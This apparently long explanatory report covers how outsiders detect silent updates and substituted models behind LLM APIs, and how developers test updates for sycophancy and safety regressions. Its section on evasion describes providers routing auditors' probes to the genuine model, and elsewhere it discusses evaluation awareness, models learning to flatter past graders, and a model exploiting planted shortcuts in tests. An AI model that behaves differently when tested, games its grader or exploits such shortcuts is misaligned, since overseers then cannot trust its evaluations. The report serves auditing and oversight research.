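| Border inputs | Model equality testing at temperature 0 | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
| Border inputs | Model equality testing at temperature 0, with more samples | 0.88 | $67 |

The costs in the two studies aren't directly comparable. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so a test with ten responses on each side needs 20 hours of data. The $2.20 matches the price of a complete border-input check every hour. Either amount is trivial for a company that depends on the model.

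Border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, and log probabilities also detected single steps well. A real update involves far more training, so both methods should easily detect a full round of post-training on any endpoint where they can be used. Both were less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

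Model equality testing does worse here than in its own paper largely because the changes are smaller. It reliably detected deleted weights only when about half were gone, whereas the log-probability method could detect the loss of one in a thousand. The ranking calls for some caution because the team that created TinyChange also invented the two methods that do best on it, and because the margins of error for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap in the first study. The large difference in cost is much harder to dispute, because it follows from requesting one token instead of thousands.

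### Changes found on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues used the log-probability method to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's. Since they didn't know when models had really changed, they set a strict threshold, reporting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

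| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The three exceptions include xAI's Grok 4 and the version of GPT-4o that Microsoft hosts on Azure. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but that only partly explains the imbalance, because OpenAI and xAI together had one change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring, when the average rate would have produced about eight. A hosting company can change what it serves even when a model's weights are published, so an open-weight model is not necessarily the more stable choice for a customer.

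The absence of alarms at OpenAI suggests that there were no large changes, but it doesn't rule out small ones. S exceeds 1.0 only when token probabilities change by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The benchmark tests had no such threshold, so monitoring in the field could have missed a small round of fine-tuning that the benchmark tests would have detected. The count of 37 changes may also be slightly too high, because two of them occurred on free endpoints and appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models as well.

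In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers whether they had made a change and what it was. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The causes of all the suspected changes in this study therefore remain unconfirmed.

In the border-input study, researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. To exclude the occasional chance result from three draws, they counted a change only if the responses had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights.

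Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, according to its changelog, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap. This is only a guess, because Together's changelog is weak evidence of what other companies did.

Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The newer method may have detected smaller changes, but the difference could also be due to the studies covering different endpoints at different times, or to chance, since there were only eight changes.

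### Catching substituted models

Outside tests can also reveal that a provider is secretly serving a cheaper model than the customer paid for. The auditor compares the service with a trusted source of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues tried several techniques and found that simple ones fail against subtle substitutions. They trained classifiers to recognize a model from its writing style, which earlier researchers had done with about 98 percent accuracy for models from different families. On original and quantized versions of the same model, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model for its name usually revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could generally make it claim another identity.

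Model equality testing also did badly in some of their experiments. On smaller models, its power to detect quantized versions stayed below 20 percent and was often close to the false alarm rate of 5 percent. This is well below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, which suggests that a median over several models and kinds of change may be a poor predictor of the test's power in a particular case.

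The problem is worst with resellers, which offer access to many companies' models through one account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, answers to mathematics and science questions from both the supposed GPT-5 and the supposed GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

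Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use questions that are easier to score. They repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models are poor at choosing randomly and differ in which answers they pick most often, so the shares of each answer serve as a fingerprint. The auditor compares the shares on each question with those from the official service, then combines the p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, because two models may pick the same colour most often but different numbers.

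With five questions and 250 requests, the method detected most substitutions among 16 recent models. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models that the researchers priced. If the auditor has fingerprints of other models, the method can also estimate which one the reseller is using and for what share of requests. The researchers tested this last part only in simulations based on stored answers.

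### What an alarm leaves open

All these methods detect any change in the distribution of responses, whether it comes from the weights or from the instructions, software and chips around them. At Chutes, one suspected change altered the text of the tokens while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to the instructions or settings could make the same model fail their test, although some models were much more sensitive than others. They say their test alone cannot identify the cause.

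An auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause of a change. If several companies host the same open-weight model and only one of them shows a change, that company's servers or settings are the likely cause. For a closed model with one provider, the auditor has little to compare it with. The log-probability study argues that users should be told about any systematic change, whatever its source, because any such change can break software or spoil an experiment. This is reasonable for a programmer who needs stable output, but less helpful for someone who wants to know whether a company has retrained its model on users' ratings.

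An alarm also doesn't show that the model has become worse, or that anyone would notice the difference. A single step of fine-tuning is detectable but probably makes no practical difference to most conversations. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance moderately predicted differences in programming accuracy between hosts (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of hosts gave very different responses but were about equally accurate, because both were mostly wrong in different ways. Methods that examine only the first token can also miss a change that begins later, such as an adjustment that makes replies stop sooner. Finding out whether an update has made a model more sycophantic or less accurate requires testing for that directly, as Chen and colleagues did with the two versions of GPT-4.

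The methods also work through APIs, where an auditor can send the same request thousands of times with nothing added to it. A chat website adds its own instructions and possibly memories, and normally doesn't let users control the temperature. In April 2025, a monitor testing a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API would probably have recorded nothing unusual while ChatGPT was flattering its users. Reasoning models can be hard to test even through an API. Two endpoints in the border-input study hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token it produced.

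### Partial changes and evasion

A change that affects only some requests is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends a share p of requests to the advertised model and the rest to a substitute:

P_mixed = p P_spec + (1 − p) P_alt

The MMD is a squared distance, so mixing multiplies it by (1 − p)², where 1 − p is the share of requests the substitute answers. If that share is 20 percent, the distance is 4 percent of what it would be under full substitution. The log-probability method uses differences that are not squared, so 20 percent of its signal would remain.

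The same formula applies to an honest company's gradual rollout or a routing fault. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected only 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, so a monitor that sent 24 independent requests a day would have had an 82 percent chance of missing the affected servers on any one day. When the bug peaked at 16 percent of requests, the monitor would almost certainly have reached those servers, but a few odd responses among 24 might not have raised an alarm.

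A provider that wants to avoid detection could also recognize an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such tricks risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Auditors can also vary their prompts, which should be easier with border inputs because many models have dozens of them. They would have to find new border inputs for each model, since one that works on one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work on another.

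Providers can also limit what auditors see, intentionally or not. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full set of scores through a feature of some APIs, several major providers removed or restricted the feature. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which made one-token monitoring there more expensive. Chauvin and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI did this to prevent audits. According to *Silent Updates*, six of nine providers also have terms that restrict benchmarking, or prohibit competitive use in ways that may deter independent evaluation.

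Stronger guarantees require the provider's help. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can give customers cryptographic evidence of which model is running. Providers would need suitable hardware and would have to agree to offer this. They could also prove mathematically that a reply came from particular weights, but one recent method took several minutes to generate such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, far too slow for a chatbot.

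## Testing and recording updates before and after release

An outside auditor can often tell that a hosted model has changed, but seldom how. The developer has both sets of weights, so it can run the old and new versions on the same prompts and compare the replies. It can then release the new version to a small share of users, watch for problems and keep the old checkpoint ready to restore. OpenAI did much of this before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and still released it, partly because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's system cards, its published reports on the safety testing of new models, now describe in fairly good detail what such comparisons can detect.

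### Old and new versions on the same prompts

The developer chooses behaviours to measure and collects prompts likely to bring them out. Each version answers every prompt, and people or another language model grade the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four successive versions of ChatGPT's Instant model on conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The table gives the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules without filters or other safeguards outside the model.

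| Category | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 98.1 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3* |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

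The asterisks mark statistically significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which ignores every prompt on which both versions succeed or both fail. If the versions are equally good, which one fails on each remaining prompt is like a fair coin toss. Suppose the new version fails on 12 of these prompts and the old one on the other 2. Fourteen fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven only 1.3 percent of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

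The number of prompts a developer needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. When each version answers its own set of independent prompts, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of prompts per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80 percent. Detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 5 to 8 percent takes about 1,055 prompts per version, while a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes more than 8,000.

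Giving both versions the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed, because the versions tend to fail on many of the same ones. If both fail on the same 4 percent of prompts, only the old version fails on another 1 percent, and only the new version fails on another 4 percent, about 430 prompts are enough to detect the difference. Padding the set with reworded prompts increases the number needed. If a developer writes five versions of each question and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs three times as many prompts as the formula gives.

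Some of OpenAI's sets may be much smaller than this. OpenAI does not give their sizes, but we can estimate one from the row for extremism. GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 5.7 percent of the time, yet the difference was not significant. Six failures by the new version and none by the old would have been significant at the usual 5 percent threshold (p = 0.03), so the new version failed at most five times. If OpenAI scored one reply per prompt, the set contained fewer than 90 prompts. A test of that size would usually miss a rise from 5 to 8 percent.

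OpenAI calls the new model comparable to its predecessor in the six categories without a significant change, although failures on hate rose from 9.6 to 17.3 percent. That rise may be due to chance, but a test that cannot detect a moderate change provides little evidence that the two models are comparable.

Comparing each version only with the one before can also hide a gradual decline, as it can with Cursor's checkpoints. On sexual content involving minors, the failure rate rose with each version, from 7.6 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant to 19 percent for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last increase for statistical significance and found that it was not significant. The prompts are deliberately hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

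A significant result can be misleading too. With eight independent categories and a 5 percent threshold, an update that changes nothing has a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Graders also make mistakes. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a drop in the score for hate. Someone had to read the failed conversations to trace the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

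### When a test finds no failures

A model can pass every test conversation and still fail at a low rate after release. If it fails with probability p in each conversation, and conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a 95 percent confidence upper limit on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, which is 500,000 failures if 500 million people each have one conversation. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million conversations without a failure, and they would have to resemble users' real conversations.

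OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very difficult hacking exercises in which OpenAI planted decoys that offered a forbidden shortcut. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is strong evidence of an improvement on this test, but six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

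The arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, among the limitations of its results. A larger sample does not reduce the resulting error, because the error affects every conversation in the same direction.

### Replayed and simulated conversations

Hard prompts help find faults but do not show how often users will meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to measuring this. OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply from each and had the new model write another. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 470 violations per million outputs.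 At that rate, a developer would need roughly 215,000 conversations to find 100 violations.

OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large regressions. It acknowledged that traffic changes over time and that it could not always rebuild a conversation's original context. Replays can also miss behaviour that builds slowly, such as sycophancy, because everything before the last reply comes from a conversation with the old model. If the new model would have encouraged a user's delusion from the first message, the user might have been saying quite different things by the tenth, and the replay would not include them.

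Simulated users can fill some of this gap. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user talks to the model at length about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, basing each message on the model's previous replies. The tests count a violation anywhere in the conversation. Their weakness is that the developer has to invent the simulated user's character and persistence. Replayed traffic comes from real users, but its conversation histories are fixed, so the two methods work best together.

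OpenAI also used replay to test GPT-6 Astra as a programming agent, with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff. The new model received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that its employees' work differs from its customers', so it treated the result mostly as evidence about internal use.

### Deciding what counts as sycophancy

A developer can count sycophantic replies only after defining them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes a passage from OpenAI's Model Spec that suggests two tests. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. On subjective ones, such as whether a business plan is good, the assistant should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not hand out praise.

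For the first kind, a tester can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user. Suppose the old model answers 90 percent of the neutral questions correctly and 84 percent of those with an opinion, while the new model scores 94 and 86. A user with a mistaken opinion is now more likely to get the right answer, but the opinion lowers the model's score by 8 points instead of 6. The update improves accuracy but increases deference, so the developer has to decide beforehand which measure will determine approval.

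Tests of praise are harder to score because the grader must judge how much praise the work deserves. A model can avoid empty compliments and still accept a false premise, or correct every factual error while calling the user brilliant.

Researchers have produced measures for different aspects of sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) treats sycophancy as deference about what is true and measures it on a continuous scale. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) focuses on excessive praise. *SWAY* (2026) takes a counterfactual approach, which generally means changing one feature of a prompt and seeing how the response changes. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) uses psychometrics, the methods psychologists use to check that a questionnaire measures what it should. The title of a 2026 survey of experts by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues calls sycophancy a "fragmented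 construct".

The earlier comparison of Spiral-Bench with Tim Hua's tests showed that changing the simulated user can reverse the ranking of two models. A single sycophancy score is therefore a poor basis for approving a release. Separate scores for deference, praise and encouragement of delusions would at least show which behaviour had changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is the clearest case of a developer publishing such a score for a named model. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040 (lower scores are better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a fall of 69 percent could mean a drop from 10 percent of replies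 to 3.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.31 percent.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes a good score less informative, because the model may have learned to flatter in ways the grader does not detect. Georgetown Law reported a similar worry among experts that sycophancy will become more skilful and harder to detect. OpenAI does not explain whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results. Outside evidence offers some reassurance. Kirgis and colleagues used their own conversations and graders and also found much less harmful behaviour in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o.

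Studies of users, such as the one Tech Policy Press summarized, suggest that a test should measure more than users' opinions of the replies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), on people's ratings of sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, distinguishes accuracy from approval in its title. A developer could ask volunteers to make a decision after talking to each version, then check the decision against known facts or ask about it again some weeks later. This would take much longer than collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it would measure the harm that people worry about.

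### Small releases, monitoring and rollback

Releasing an update to a small share of users exposes it to requests that nobody thought to test. If a product has 500 million users, a release to one percent of them reaches 5 million people. If each has one conversation and one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, the release produces about 5,000 failures. The developer still has to recognize those failures, and the people in the trial bear the risk.

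Trials with users sometimes give different results from tests on fixed prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, both on standard prompts and in simulated conversations. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm during online experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the disparity. Two months later, the card for GPT-5.5 Instant contained a similar promise.

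Both results could be right. Failures on the standard self-harm prompts rose by about 5 percentage points. If one in 10,000 conversations is that difficult, the overall failure rate would rise by only 5 per million, which an online experiment could easily miss. Yet a bad reply may do the most damage in those few conversations. The online evidence was still weak evidence against a rare harm, though it was better than in April 2025, because this time OpenAI looked for bad responses instead of relying on signs that users liked the model.

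Monitoring continues after the full release. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The process worked as it should, because monitoring caught an apparent side effect and OpenAI still had the old version. However, this kind of monitoring depends on a classifier for the fault, and friendly agreement with a bad idea might not have set off any flag.

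A rollback also leaves some effects in place. People may already have acted on the faulty version's advice or may still believe what it told them, and a conversation or stored memory from that version can carry its tone into later replies. Writers at Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed people who received the sycophantic answers in April that those answers raised safety concerns.

Even a well-tested model can behave differently when the software around it changes. GPT-5 launched with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models and which responses they preferred. Testing each model alone would not show the effect of sending more conversations to one of them, so the router needs testing too.

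### OpenAI's promises and its record

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes to its process. The table compares five of them with what it has published since.

| Promise | Published record |
|---|---|
| Treat faults in behaviour, including personality, as grounds to block a launch | Blocking alignment tests before internal use of GPT-6 Astra; no blocking threshold for personality in the GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.5 Instant cards |
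| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | Scores for GPT-5; none in the GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.5 Instant cards |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | No mention in the model release notes from June 2025 to August 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates | Short notices of changes in tone |
| Explain each update's known limitations | Missing from the notices of changes in tone |

OpenAI's first promise was to block launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. This is the most important promise and the hardest to check, because a company that kept it might never mention the versions it rejected. The Instant cards show that a significant regression does not automatically block a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant with worse scores on gore and sexual content and relied on other safeguards, including filters for graphic sexual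 material and extra restrictions for people it believes are under 18. That decision may be reasonable, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what would have changed it.

The missing sycophancy scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI promised to run the evaluations but did not promise to publish them, and it does publish tests of emotional reliance, a related problem. Still, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant were updates to a model that people use for everyday conversation, where the score matters most. A Georgetown Law paper criticised OpenAI in July 2025 for publishing only general summaries of its fixes and not arranging independent verification. OpenAI addressed part of this criticism a week later in the GPT-5 card, but outsiders cannot tell from the later cards whether the improvement lasted.

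OpenAI has done better at giving notice. When the April update came out, The Decoder wrote that there was "as usual" no official changelog. On 12 May 2025, ten days after making its promises, OpenAI announced a minor change to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images. Between January and May 2026, it published at least five notices about the tone or style of its Instant models. In the 16 March notice, OpenAI said the model would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

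None of the five described known limitations of the new behaviour. OpenAI has done so elsewhere. Its June 2025 note on a voice update warned of lower audio quality and occasional sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The omission matters most for GPT-5.3 Instant, because the release note of 3 March 2026 mentioned better answers and fewer unnecessary caveats but not the worse results on self-harm in the system card. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported the safety trade-offs alongside the improvements, as the release note could have done.

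The notes are also an incomplete history of ChatGPT because they omit the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem. It had also accidentally reduced the time for users who had chosen the extended setting. These were changes to settings and did not alter the model's weights.

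A good record has to identify the version that the developer tested. OpenAI came close to this with its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, which it trained to respond better to people in distress and announced the same day. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compared the 15 August version of the default model with the new one, using OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI published it on 27 October, after more than three weeks of public use.

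By contrast, the GPT-5.3 Instant card covers the version that OpenAI shipped on 26 February 2026. OpenAI changed the model's tone on 16 March, so the published scores were then for an earlier version. Later cards do not fully solve this, because OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of older models, whose scores can differ from those published at launch. The GPT-6 Astra card is an improvement because it has a dated change log, which includes a correction to health scores that OpenAI had measured with the wrong configuration.

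The record should also include the system prompt. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the April 2025 update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The personality change of 22 January 2026 was an update to the system prompt, so a log that listed only new weights would leave out both that change and the April system message.

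Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a snapshot fixed, and it has published detailed accounts of faults in its infrastructure and of changes to Claude Code. Google lists the retired model names that it redirects to replacements. These records help programmers find out whether a named model has changed. A redirect notice is less useful for finding out whether the replacement agrees with users more often. That requires a comparison of behaviour like the one OpenAI published for GPT-5 Instant.

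### The cost of slower updates

More testing would also delay repairs. OpenAI estimated that the October 2025 update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. If the old version gave 1,000 such responses a day and OpenAI had held the update until it was ready to publish the evaluations 24 days later, users would have received 15,600 to 19,200 more of them. In its May 2025 post, OpenAI said that real-world use reveals subtle problems its tests miss, and that it would keep moving quickly to fix them.

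Extra tests can also block good updates. If a developer uses 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 64 percent of harmless updates would set off at least one alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real faults, unless the developer also tested with more prompts. Staff would have to investigate each alarm, as they did with the translation requests.

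Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the update. Let q be the chance that an update is harmful, c the chance that further review would catch the fault, H the harm a bad update does each day, and k the days until a rollback. Let G be the harm a good update prevents each day, and d the length of the delay. Review reduces expected harm if

q × c × H × k > (1 − q) × G × d

Suppose 5 percent of updates are harmful, two more days of review would catch half of those, and a rollback takes four days. The left side is then 0.1H and the right side 1.9G, so the delay is worthwhile only if a bad update does more than 19 times as much harm per day as a good one prevents. An urgent repair might not meet that condition, but an update that makes the assistant chattier almost certainly would, because users lose little by waiting for it.

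This is a reason not to give every update the same review, but it does not justify rushing out personality changes, which can look minor and are rarely urgent. A gradual rollout also weakens the case for haste, since a developer can start with a small share of users and limit the harm while it watches for problems. Returning to a version that has already been in use needs less scrutiny than releasing a new one, so a developer can keep rollbacks fast even if it slows down all other updates.

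Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle to testing than the need for quick repairs. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that, by April 2025, OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that the company launched GPT-4.1 that month before publishing a safety report. Neither GPT-4.1 nor the sycophantic GPT-4o was an emergency fix, and a few more days of testing would have done users little harm.
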